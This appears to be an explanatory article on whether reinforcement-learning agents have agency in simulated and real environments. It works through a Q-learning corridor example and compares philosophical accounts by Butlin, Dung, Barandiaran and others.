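# Agency in reinforcement-learning agents, in simulated environments and in the real world

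## How a reinforcement-learning agent acts, and what "simulated" and "real" mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what happens, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that its later actions score higher. Researchers have used the method to play board games and video games, control robots, and manage energy storage.

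Outside the field, the word "agent" usually means more than that. An agent acts for a purpose, whereas things merely happen to a stone. People disagree about whether a program trained by reinforcement has agency in this fuller sense, and part of the dispute concerns where the program's actions take place. Many such programs act only inside a simulation, while others move physical objects, spend money or deal with people.

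Calling a reinforcement-learning system an "agent" does not settle whether it has agency. Sutton and Barto explain their use of the term in a footnote to the third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Engineers would say "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal", but Sutton and Barto chose "agent", "environment" and "action" because more readers would understand them.

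### The loop

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives some representation of the state of its environment and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The record of a run is therefore a repeating sequence of state, action and reward. The agent selects actions using a rule called the policy, which can be a lookup table for a small problem but is usually a neural network for a large one.

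In the basic theory, the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. The whole environment can then be described by one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The mathematics includes nothing else about the environment, not even whether it is physical or simulated.

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery and runs out of power, the reward is −3, because someone has to rescue it. All of this fits in a table of about a dozen rows. A program that draws the next state and reward from that table is already a simulator of the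 robot. An agent trained on it faces exactly the problem that the table describes, whereas in the office a reward of −3 means that a person has to carry the robot to its charger.

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be formalised as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. Whoever sets up the task defines that number. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the result they want, not particular ways of reaching it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game.

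An episode is one run from start to end, such as a play of a game or a trip through a maze. The environment then resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Some tasks, such as running an industrial process, have no natural end, and the theory covers them separately. The discount, a number γ between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ². The value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

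Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors are therefore outside the agent, as are an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The computation of the reward is also outside the agent, even if it runs on the same machine, because the reward defines the task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, since one can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

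The line between agent and environment can also move with the purpose of the analysis. In Sutton and Barto's example of a driver, the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, tyre torques, or choices of where to go. This flexibility has led to a dispute about whether agents exist apart from a choice of description.

By this convention, an agent only chooses actions, and something outside it carries them out, in a factory or anywhere else.

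### A corridor with two states

A small example shows how the learning works. A trolley stands at a junction in a corridor (state 1). If it goes left, it reaches a nearby cupboard, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. If it goes right, it receives a reward of 0 and moves further along the corridor to state 2. One more step takes it to a ward, where it receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends.

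Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After every action it compares the old estimate with what has just happened. The gap between them, as Butlin (2022) sets it out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, is

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new state. The algorithm then moves the old estimate part of the way across the gap. The learning rate fixes how far.

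In this example, the learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9 and all estimates start at 0. In the first episode the trolley happens to go right. It receives 0 and arrives in a state whose only action has an estimate of 0, so the estimate for "right" stays at 0. Then it takes the last step and receives 10. This is 10 more than the estimate for that step, so the estimate rises by half of 10, to 5.

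In the second episode the trolley goes right again. The immediate reward is still 0, but state 2 now has an action worth 5. The gap for "right" is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate rises by half of that, to 2.25. Further episodes continue the climb:

| Episodes to the right | Estimate for "right" in state 1 | Estimate for the last step in state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
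| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| In the limit | 9 | 10 |

The estimate for "left" can never exceed 1, because "left" only ever leads to a reward of 1. It would be 0.5 after one try, 0.75 after two, and closer to 1 with each further try. Two trips to the right are therefore enough to put "right" ahead permanently, even though its immediate reward is always 0. The method passes credit for the 10 back one step, to the action that made it reachable, and Butlin bases an account of agency on this feature.

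The agent's preference for "right" depends on the discount, γ. "Right" is eventually worth 10γ, so with γ below 0.1 the same algorithm in the same corridor would settle on the cupboard.

The agent also has to try different actions. Suppose the first episode had gone left. "Left" would then have a value of 0.5 and "right" a value of 0, and a program that always chose the higher value would go to the cupboard forever. Practical algorithms avoid this by exploring, for instance by choosing at random on a small fraction of steps.

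At the end of training there are three numbers and a rule to take the largest one available. The same policy could steer a simulated trolley, where "right" changes a coordinate in a program, or a real trolley in a busy hospital corridor, where "right" sends a voltage to a motor. In the program, a random try takes a little computing time and a reset takes one line of code. In the hospital, a random try sends a heavy object moving among patients, and someone has to push the trolley back to the junction to reset it. The reset does not undo a collision with a visitor. Unless a designer has included people in the states or the rewards, training would produce the same three numbers whether or not the trolley hit anyone.

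### Simulated is one thing, digital another

An environment is simulated if a program computes it and its events are meant to have no consequences outside it. This is separate from whether the agent only receives and produces data or senses and moves material things, so something can happen on a computer without being simulated. A bank transfer, for example, is entirely digital, but it leaves one person with less money and another with more.

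| | Events meant to stay inside | Events with consequences for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital | The computed corridor; a video game used for training | A bank transfer; an order from an online shop |
| Physical | A trolley in a fenced test hall, with dummies for pedestrians | A trolley in a working hospital |

(The test hall is not a simulated environment in the strict sense, because no program computes it. It does the same job.)

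In the section *Embedded and Simulated Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Poole and Mackworth distinguish an embedded agent, which runs in a real domain and senses it, from a simulated agent, whose commands go to a program that returns suitable percepts. They treat simulation mainly as a way to test agents. It makes sense when the body is expensive to build or the environment is dangerous, and it lets engineers try unusual combinations of conditions that would be hard to arrange in the real world. They add that the agent must run embedded to be useful.

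That is plainly right about trolleys, since a simulated trolley delivers nothing to anybody. It is less clear for a program that plays chess, because a game of chess on a computer is still a game of chess. Their remark that in reinforcement learning the agent improves "while interacting with the real world" is true of only some reinforcement learning. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe photo-realistic simulators built so that agents can learn by trial and error inside the simulation, with less risk of harm.

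A "real domain" need not be physical. Elsewhere in the same textbook, in *Agents and Environments*, Poole and Mackworth describe an agent that buys paper. It may issue a command to buy 12 rolls at $2.10 and still not buy them, because the connection might fail, the shop might have run out, or the price might have changed in the meantime. No robot is involved, but the gap between command and result is the same as the gap between a voltage and the turn of a wheel. The agent cannot set the shop's stock or prices at will, so by Sutton and Barto's rule the shop is part of its environment.

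Chai and Railton sort agents by the medium in which they perceive and act. Digital agents do both entirely within digital environments; their examples include programs that operate websites or write code. Embodied agents, such as robots and autonomous vehicles, sense and act on the physical world. Chai and Railton place perceptual agents between these two groups. Perceptual agents take in information from the physical world but act mainly through digital channels, as a health monitor does when it sends a recommendation.

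The classification is useful, but it doesn't show how serious an agent's mistakes can be. A coding agent working on a practice problem and one with access to a hospital's records are both digital, but a mistake matters much more at the hospital. An agent without motors can also affect the physical world. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that guide a wearer through a task. The program gives instructions, the wearer carries them out, and the program adapts its next instruction to what the wearer has done. Poole and Mackworth already allowed for such a case in *Agents Situated in Environments*, where an agent may consist of an advice-giving computer and the human who supplies its perceptions and carries out the task.

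### Definitions from the 1990s

Researchers were already divided in the 1990s over whether an agent has to act in the real world. The spread of "software agents", programs that worked in file systems and on networks, had made it urgent to say how an agent differed from any other program. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) compared ten definitions then in use. It quotes a 1991 Carnegie Mellon technical report in which José Brustoloni defined autonomous agents as "systems capable of autonomous, purposeful action in the real world". Brustoloni also required agents to respond in good time to external events whose timing they do not control. Franklin and Graesser concluded that his definition excludes software agents, and programs in general.

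On that reading, the hospital trolley can be an agent and the simulated one cannot, whatever its policy. The reading may be too strict. Later in the same paper, Franklin and Graesser describe how Brustoloni's 1991 report divides agents into those that regulate, those that plan and those that adapt, and they call this a taxonomy of software agents. If that label is right, Brustoloni can hardly have meant "the real world" to exclude all software. A program that bought paper from an actual shop would be a natural candidate for an agent, because its actions would have consequences outside the computer.

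In *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995), Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defined autonomous agents as computational systems that inhabit a complex, dynamic environment, sense and act in it autonomously, and by doing so realise the goals or tasks they were designed for. She set no other condition on the environment. In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (1994), she wrote that a goal could be a state to reach, an internal need to keep within bounds, or a reward to maximise, which covers reinforcement learning directly.

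The habitats Maes listed for agents were the physical world (a vacuuming robot), the "cyberspace" of computers and networks (a program that searches for data), and simulated physical environments (a synthetic actor in an animated world). She listed networks and simulations separately, although the word "digital" often covers both. She also noted mixtures, such as a system called ALIVE in which animated characters used a real camera to react to a real person's movements.

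The two-state corridor would probably fail Maes's test because it is neither complex nor dynamic, as nothing moves except the trolley. A hospital corridor full of people would pass. Her definition does not exclude simulated environments, so a simulated corridor with enough simulated people in it would pass too.

Franklin and Graesser's own definition is broader still. An autonomous agent is a system that is situated in and part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of "its own agenda", and affects through its actions what it will sense later. The agenda may come from evolution or from a designer. They added these conditions because every program would be an agent if an environment were just whatever supplies input and receives output. Their definition excludes a payroll program, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once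 and then stops until it is called again. The definition does include a thermostat, which they accepted as a consequence of capturing only the essentials.

The computed trolley seems to qualify as an agent as well. It receives state 2 because it went right in state 1, and its designer's reward supplies the agenda. But Franklin and Graesser say that "Systems are agents or not with respect to some environment." Their example is a robot with only visual sensors, which stops being an agent when the lights are off. By the same reasoning, the computed trolley is an agent with respect to the program that computes its surroundings, but not with respect to the hospital, where it senses nothing and moves nothing. Brustoloni, by insisting on the real world, therefore decided in advance which environment counts, and that decision needs an argument beyond the definition itself.

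## The view that learning from consequences makes an agent in any environment

Several philosophers hold that a program is an agent if it behaves in a certain way because it has learned from the consequences of its behaviour. Those consequences can come from a physical environment, such as a hospital corridor, or from another program. Unlike Brustoloni's condition, this view does not make agency depend on where the program acts.

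The claim concerns minimal agency, the least a system must have to count as an agent. People make plans together, feel emotions and reflect on their motives, but Butlin treats none of this as essential to agency. He wants to identify what distinguishes a bird from a glacier. Both interact with their surroundings, but a glacier has nothing to achieve, so it cannot do well or badly.

### Dretske on behaviour and thought

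The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought. As Butlin summarises the theory, a system's output is an action if the system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment, has learned to produce the output when it is in that state, and learned this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

A bird can learn to eat red pellets. When it sees one, its visual system enters a particular state. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and a connection forms between the state and the pecking. If the state had occurred whether or not a red pellet was there, pecking would not have been rewarded and the connection would not have formed. The bird now pecks because of what the state indicates, and Dretske was willing to call that state a belief that red pellets are present.

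Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause to explain this "because". His example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer's cursor. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the "structuring causes", which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. In the two-state corridor, the sensor reading at the junction triggers the trolley's right turn, and training is why that reading leads to a right turn rather than a left. The corridor need not be physical, because a simulated trolley's reading correlates with a coordinate in a program, and that coordinate is a feature of the trolley's environment.

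Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that evolution or a designer could set up the link between state and behaviour just as well as learning could. One answer is that thermostats and plants would then be agents. A thermostat has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske used as an example, change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must correlate with the season. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, and it will not persuade anyone who, like Franklin and Graesser, accepts that a thermostat is an agent.

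Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives a better reason. An agent needs control over what it does, which means that the mechanism behind its actions must belong to it, and a mechanism comes to belong to a system through learning. Räz's example is a small reinforcement-learning program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program, which starts with no information about what the arrows signal, has to learn from rewards which move follows which arrow. The designers chose the learning rule but not the response to a left arrow, so that response is at least a candidate for being "up to" the program. Räz claims only a rudimentary degree of agency for it.

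### Butlin's two conditions

Butlin accepts Dretske's claim that agency requires learning but argues that his conditions are too weak overall. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigns a probability to each category for an image, receives the correct label, and adjusts its weights to make that label more likely. After enough images, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pandas. The network answers "panda" because training preserved the weights that linked this pattern to that answer. All three of Dretske's conditions hold, yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, but that is not enough for agency, since hearts perform functions too.

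AlexNet's training gives it the right answer for every image, and its own answer has no effect on which image comes next. A reinforcement learner gets only a score, and its output helps to determine its next input. To do well it has to learn how to reach situations where high scores are available, sometimes through actions that earn nothing. Butlin builds his definition on this difference. An entity is an agent if and only if:

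1. it responds to different inputs with different outputs, and learning is part of the reason why; and
2. the process that shaped these responses is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about which inputs follow from which outputs influences the process, and the process works to increase a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

The trolley in the corridor meets both conditions, because the term γQ(s′, a′) makes its learning depend on the value of what it can reach after choosing "right". If γ were 0, the term would vanish and the trolley would learn only the immediate reward for each action, so it would fail the second condition. If γ were 0.05, the trolley would still end up at the cupboard, but it would pass, because later consequences only have to influence the learning, whether or not the program ends up preferring them.

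Neither condition requires a physical environment. In 2015, a program called DQN reached human-level scores on Atari games, with the screen's pixels as its input and the game score as its reward. Butlin counts it as an agent because of what it learned inside those games.

### Which programs pass

Q-learning passes because it credits earlier actions for later rewards. A model-based learner gets the same result by planning ahead. R-Max, a 2002 algorithm, keeps one table of the predicted state after each action and another of the predicted reward in each state. It adds up the predicted rewards for every possible sequence of actions, up to a fixed number of steps, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. Once an R-Max trolley has explored the corridor, a two-step search finds a reward of 10 on the right and 1 on the left, so the trolley turns right. With a one-step search,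 it would find 0 on the right and 1 on the left, and go to the cupboard.

Monte Carlo control is a less obvious case. The program follows a fixed policy for many episodes and averages the total reward that came after each action in each state. Then it shifts its policy towards the actions with higher averages and repeats. In the corridor, every trip to the right gives a discounted total of 9, so "right" averages 9. The program never represents that "right" leads to state 2, but where "right" leads still affects the total, and Butlin considers that influence enough.

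On this view, planners and bandit learners generally do not count as agents. A planner, in this sense, computes the best policy from a finished model of its environment, which a programmer supplies, and learns nothing. A bandit learner (named after slot machines) chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payouts to find the best one. It learns, but its actions do not change the situation it faces next, so there are no later consequences to exploit. A bandit program that affects travellers is no more an agent than one that plays slot machines, because how much its choices matter to people is irrelevant on this view. Räz's defender may not count either, if the attacker picks its next arrow regardless of what the defender did.

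The view has a strange implication for planners. Once R-Max has explored the corridor, its tables contain the same entries a programmer would have written, and it does the same arithmetic with them. On this view, it counts as an agent because it filled in the tables itself.

### Frozen policies and copies

Butlin starts with actions. An output is an action if the right kind of learning explains it, and an agent is whatever performs actions. The trolley is therefore still an agent if engineers stop training it when its policy is good enough and then run the policy unchanged, because it still turns right as a result of turning right having led to the ward in training. It became an agent gradually, since its first moves were random and learning explained more of its behaviour over time. Butlin sees some attraction in the alternative view that being an agent means being able to learn, which would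 imply that the trolley stopped being an agent when training ended, but prefers the account based on actions.

Butlin argues that the alternative, looking only at what happens inside a program at the moment it acts, would not distinguish AlexNet from DQN. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

This reliance on history leads to Butlin's most disputable conclusion. Suppose someone lists what the trained trolley does in each state and uses supervised learning to train a second trolley on the list, with "right" as the correct label for the junction. The copy turns right wherever the original does, but Butlin holds that only the original is an agent. The reward at the ward explains why "right" is on the list, but the copy's own training only corrected mismatches with the list and wasn't affected by where turning right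 leads.

If both policies are frozen, nobody can tell the two trolleys apart by watching them in the corridor. The verdict is therefore hard to accept for anyone who thinks a theory of agency should be neutral about origins. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* counts such neutrality as a virtue, mainly because a neutral theory does not rule out agents that evolution did not produce. But Dung is not wholly neutral himself. Following Butlin, he holds that sensitivity to instrumental value contributes to agency only if the system learned it, because hard-wired responses are not flexible enough.

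Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, also give weight to history. They argue that reinforcement learners can have the kind of abilities agents have, which develop through practice and feedback, while systems that follow logical rules have only dispositions like the fragility of glass. They grant that an exact physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have its skills at once, but they think this is misleading about living things, whose abilities fade without practice. A dog, for example, will eventually stop sitting on command if nobody asks it to. This reason for considering history does not apply to a frozen policy, because its parameters stay the same whether or not it is used.

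Butlin accepts the odd consequences of his view. Philosophers have long discussed "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, and Butlin thinks it would not immediately be an agent.

A more ordinary case seems harder for Butlin. Suppose the hospital copies the trained trolley's numbers into twenty new trolleys. None of the twenty has ever learned anything, and Butlin's claims concern particular running systems, not the algorithms they share. It would be odd to call the first trolley an agent but not the other twenty, so copying the file should also pass on the history of learning. Yet training a trolley on a list of the first one's choices must not pass on that history, even if it produces the same numbers. One can distinguish the two cases, since copying preserves what the original learning produced whereas imitation produces something new, but that is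 a slight basis for separating agents from non-agents.

The best defence of the verdict is Butlin's idea that agents have goals, and that a goal sets a standard of success. Suppose the hospital moves the ward, so that a left turn now leads to it, but both trolleys go on turning right. The original learned to turn right to get a reward that is no longer there, so it has failed by the standard that shaped it. The copy learned to match the label "right", which hasn't changed, so it has made no mistake by its own standard. The difference in history therefore determines what counts as an error, but it doesn't help predict what either trolley will do while both policies stay frozen.

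### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes the stronger claim that learners that use a model of their environment to search forward are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The R-Max trolley represents the facts that "right" leads towards the ward and that the ward gives a reward of 10. Given its goal, these facts count in favour of turning right, and it turns right on the basis of them. The Q-learning trolley has only a number attached to "right" and represents nothing about why the number is high.

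If the ward closed and gave no reward, the R-Max trolley would turn left on its next trip once someone corrected the ward's entry in its reward table. The Q-learning trolley, with its estimates at 9 and 10 and the same learning rate and discount as before, would need six unrewarded trips before its estimate for "right" fell below 1.

Dung replies that this shows only that the system calculates the value of outcomes, which is less than philosophers usually mean by acting for a reason. The parts of the brain that control movement may do similar calculations that a person can neither notice nor reflect on. Dung therefore proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise on new evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. The R-Max trolley does not meet the last condition, because it can revise its tables but cannot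 reflect on whether the ward is worth going to. Dung leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to qualify.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) takes the opposite position, arguing that even learners without a model can have intent. This conflicts with the everyday notion of intent, which suggests planning and some grasp of causes.

On other recent accounts, agency itself requires a model. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, argues that the essential property all agents share is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions, which lets them work out what would happen if they did something else. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose three criteria: beliefs and desires ground the action, the action follows coherently from a model of the world, and an observer can trace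 its causes. On a strict reading, both definitions would count the R-Max trolley as an agent and exclude the Q-learning one, although Davoody Beni intends a flexible definition and might not read it so strictly. Neither definition gives a reason to exclude simulated environments, since R-Max can work out what would follow from a left turn in a simulated corridor as easily as in a real one.

### Degrees of agency

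A yes-or-no test for agency puts DQN and a human in the same class. Dung instead rates each system's agency on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). If one system rates higher on planning and another on autonomy, there may be no answer to which has more agency overall.

Chai and Railton also use profiles, built from seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They see these capacities as connected. A system represents its situation and the behaviours open to it, assigns expected values to those behaviours, chooses one, and revises its expectations when the outcome differs from them. A sponge larva's profile is low. It cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to anchor on a reef. The profile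 of a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room is also low, and they see little reason to deny that either is an agent.

Most of these dimensions do not depend on whether the environment is simulated.

| Dimension | What it covers | Does a simulated environment limit it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness (Dung; Chai and Railton) | Pursuing certain states or values | No |
| Autonomy (both) | Acting without outside control or prompting | No |
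| Planning (both) | Choosing steps now for the sake of later ones | No |
| Intentionality (Dung) | Having beliefs and reflecting on reasons | No |
| Representation, expectation, decision-making (Chai and Railton) | Registering a situation, valuing the options and choosing | No |
| Learning (Chai and Railton) | Revising expectations after a surprise | Only in what there is to learn |
| Efficacy (Dung) | Affecting the world without human help | Yes |

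The game-playing program AlphaZero is good evidence that learning and autonomy can develop without a physical environment. According to Chai and Railton, it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input. But a simulator can surprise an agent only in ways that the simulator's code allows. In chess, everything there is to learn follows from the rules, and a simulated corridor has wet floors only if somebody programs them.

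The environment matters directly to efficacy. Dung gives programs that play video games a low score because their environment is "only a virtual environment". For Dung, a high score requires acting directly and successfully on the physical world without human assistance or monitoring. This standard combines two separate questions, whether a human has to help and whether the effects are physical. A trolley in a simulation may need no human help, even though its effects aren't physical. A program that buys paper from an online shop changes who owns what without touching anything physical. If its purchases count as effects on the world, as they surely should, an agent can be efficacious without acting on physical things.

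A system can score low on efficacy and still be an agent. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but are agents and score highly on every other dimension. The only dimension Dung treats as indispensable is a minimal degree of goal-directedness, which the simulated trolley has.

Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, adds the degree to which a system keeps its representations consistent and its behaviour unified in purpose, a dimension he thinks accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked. This too could vary among systems that run only in simulation.

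### Language models

In 2022, Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict text were agents. During training, such a model predicts the next word of a text and adjusts according to the actual word. Its predictions do not affect which text it sees next, so it cannot learn to choose words for their later effects. In use, each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, but its training gave it no chance to learn to exploit this. Butlin described one way a chatbot could become an agent. If it could predict how a user would respond and evaluate where the conversation might go, it could choose its words for their effects.

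Developers now also train language models by reinforcement on multi-step tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. The model runs a command, reads the result, chooses another command, and receives a reward at the end if the repair works. Opening an error log earns no reward itself, just as turning right at the junction earns none, but it makes the repair possible. If the training strengthens such steps because they lead to a successful repair, the model meets both of Butlin's conditions, even if it has only worked on practice problems.

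Written reasoning can fit the same pattern. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, presents reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems and illustrates this with a puzzle: "Julia has two sisters and one brother. How many sisters does the brother have?" The worked answer begins by counting the girls. If a developer rewards only the correct final answer, training can favour that first step because it makes the right answer easier to reach.

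Training that gives one score to a whole reply is harder to classify, because the same training can be described in two ways. If the reply counts as a single action, the model faces something like a bandit problem and fails the test. If each word counts as an action, the model moves through a long series of states that its own words create, and it can pass.

Butlin does not require every output of an agent to be an action, so a model with both kinds of training need not be wholly an agent or wholly a text predictor. Its choice of which file to open might be an action, while the grammar of its sentences might come almost entirely from prediction. On his view, a model that learned to repair programs only by imitating records of another model's work would not be an agent, even if it ran the same commands. That distinction would be of little use to someone deciding how much access to give the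 two models.

On Dung's account, a model's agency depends partly on its tools. He grants that language models already have minimal goal-directedness, because attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately helps to predict what they do. Without additions, though, they lack efficacy, since they only produce text for someone else to act on. Giving a model the means to run commands would raise its efficacy without further training, whereas for Butlin the tools alone would make no difference to its agency.

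### What a simulated past aims at

Suppose engineers train the trolley entirely in a simulated corridor, freeze the policy and install it in a real trolley. At a real junction, the trolley turns right because turning right succeeded in the simulation. On Butlin's view, this makes the turn an action with a goal, but it is not obvious what the goal is.

His account of goals draws on a theory in biology that defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why selection preserved it. Learning likewise preserves the features of a system that had good effects, and on his account a reinforcement learner's goal is the reward that its learning worked to increase. In the simulation, the good effect of turning right was that a coordinate changed and the learner received a reward of 10, though no patient or nurse received anything.

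The trolley's goal is most sensibly understood as reaching the real ward, because the engineers built the simulated ward to stand for it. If the goal were to reach the simulated ward, the real trolley could never succeed, however many deliveries it made. If the goal were reward, the trolley could not succeed either, unless someone had installed a program in the hospital to compute rewards. But taking the real ward as the goal makes the goal depend partly on the engineers' intentions, and this view was appealing because the goal came from the system's own learning. Chess does not raise the problem in the same way, because winning in training already counts as winning at chess.

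The choice of answer matters when the simulator is slightly wrong. Suppose it gave the reward whenever the trolley came within half a metre of the ward door, and the real trolley now stops half a metre short, so someone has to go out to fetch the supplies. The trolley has done exactly what its learning rewarded, but it has failed to do what the engineers wanted. A frozen policy can't correct this, but if the trolley went on learning in the hospital, with a reward for each delivery that a nurse actually received, real deliveries would gradually come to explain its behaviour, and what its learning rewarded would move closer to what the engineers wanted.

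## The view that agency needs a body with something at stake

Some biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists think an agent is a system whose continued existence depends on what it does. A bacterium, for example, starves if it swims away from its food. A trolley that stops half a metre short of the ward door has failed at the task its engineers set, but its motors and program still work as well as they did before.

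### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from the largely uncontroversial idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They draw three conditions from this idea and hold that a system is a minimal agent if and only if it meets all three.

One of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency is individuality, which means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by building and repairing its own membrane. A table, a lamp and a computer are one "workplace" only because an observer groups them. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that agents must draw their own boundaries, but the regress shows only that some individuals must exist without an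 observer's help, not that every agent must be one of them.

Proponents of this view say that a robot usually counts as a single thing because of the structure that holds its parts together and its designer's purpose for it. In reinforcement learning, the boundary between agent and environment is explicitly a choice, and Sutton and Barto move it to suit the analysis.

Another condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system is a source of activity and not just something that forces act on. Energy use is a poor test of this. A gliding bird spends very little energy because the wind does most of the work, yet gliding to a target is something the bird does. Statistical tests of which changes come first have trouble too, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the terms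 on which it and its environment interact. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and K the conditions under which they affect each other:

dS/dt = F_K(S, E)

dE/dt = G_K(S, E)

These two equations are symmetrical. The asymmetry comes from a third, which holds only for some interval of time T:

Δp = H_T(S), where p is one of the conditions in K

The diver's muscle movements (changes in S) take the diver from solid ground into free fall (a change in p). The sea makes no comparable change. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what as a state, which gives some support to the view that agency depends on the observer's description.

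The last condition, normativity, is that the system regulates its activity by a norm of its own. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, but a bacterium can fail to reach food. The three conditions sort some simple cases as follows:

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Serves a norm of its own? | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
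| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if it helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The verdicts concern the activity, not the creature in general. A person with a tremor is an agent when she picks up a cup.)

Barandiaran and colleagues also describe an organisation that would meet all the conditions. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so any of them would run down on its own. The network also adjusts how it interacts with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

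Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno had already defended a chemical version of this idea in 2000. As Barandiaran and colleagues report it, a minimal autonomous agent is a chemical system that actively controls its own boundary conditions to maintain itself. A cell does this when it pumps ions through its membrane against the direction they would otherwise drift. Barandiaran and colleagues drop the restriction to chemistry. Patterns of brain activity or habits could also form a self-maintaining network, so being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary.

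### Why a programmer's reward does not count

On this account, a system that only optimises a function set by someone else is not an agent, or even a good model of one. The trolley's reward of 10 at the ward is such a function. If the engineers changed it to −10, the trolley would learn to avoid the ward with enough training, and its motors, battery and program would work as well as before. But a bacterium altered to swim away from the sugar it lives on would starve, because its need for sugar comes from its metabolism and not from a number that someone can edit.

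Barandiaran and colleagues allow an agent's norms to come from outside it. They accept that evolution and other agents shape what an agent becomes, and that people take on norms from their society. So the origin of the trolley's reward does not by itself count against it, just as bacteria can be agents without having chosen their needs. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether the system itself now upholds the norm, and whether failing to meet it affects the system.

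A low score does change a learner's estimates. The Q-learning trolley keeps its habit of turning right only as long as turning right is rewarded. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots with self-maintaining habits might one day be agents in a strong sense. The trolley's habit looks like a start, but it and the reward function do not sustain each other, because the reward function does not depend on the habit. Butlin, who derives norms from learning, would require nothing more of the trolley.

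### Jaeger's large and small worlds

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no algorithm running on today's kind of computer can be an agent. He starts with how a cell produces itself. Its metabolism makes proteins, nucleic acids and lipids, which fold and assemble into working parts only in a chemical environment that the cell keeps within narrow limits. The cell does this with transport proteins in its membrane, which its metabolism also makes. Each part of the cycle needs the others, and the cell's primary goal, to go on existing, comes from this cycle and not from an instruction. To survive, the cell also has to act on its surroundings, for instance by swimming towards nutrients.

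Jaeger argues that an algorithm has no such goal. Its programmers provide its instructions, its data, the function it optimises and its connection to the world, and it persists without effort. Computer designers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, whereas a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them. Putting an algorithm into a robot therefore doesn't remove this difference, because the sensors, the motors and the rules for using them still come from outside.

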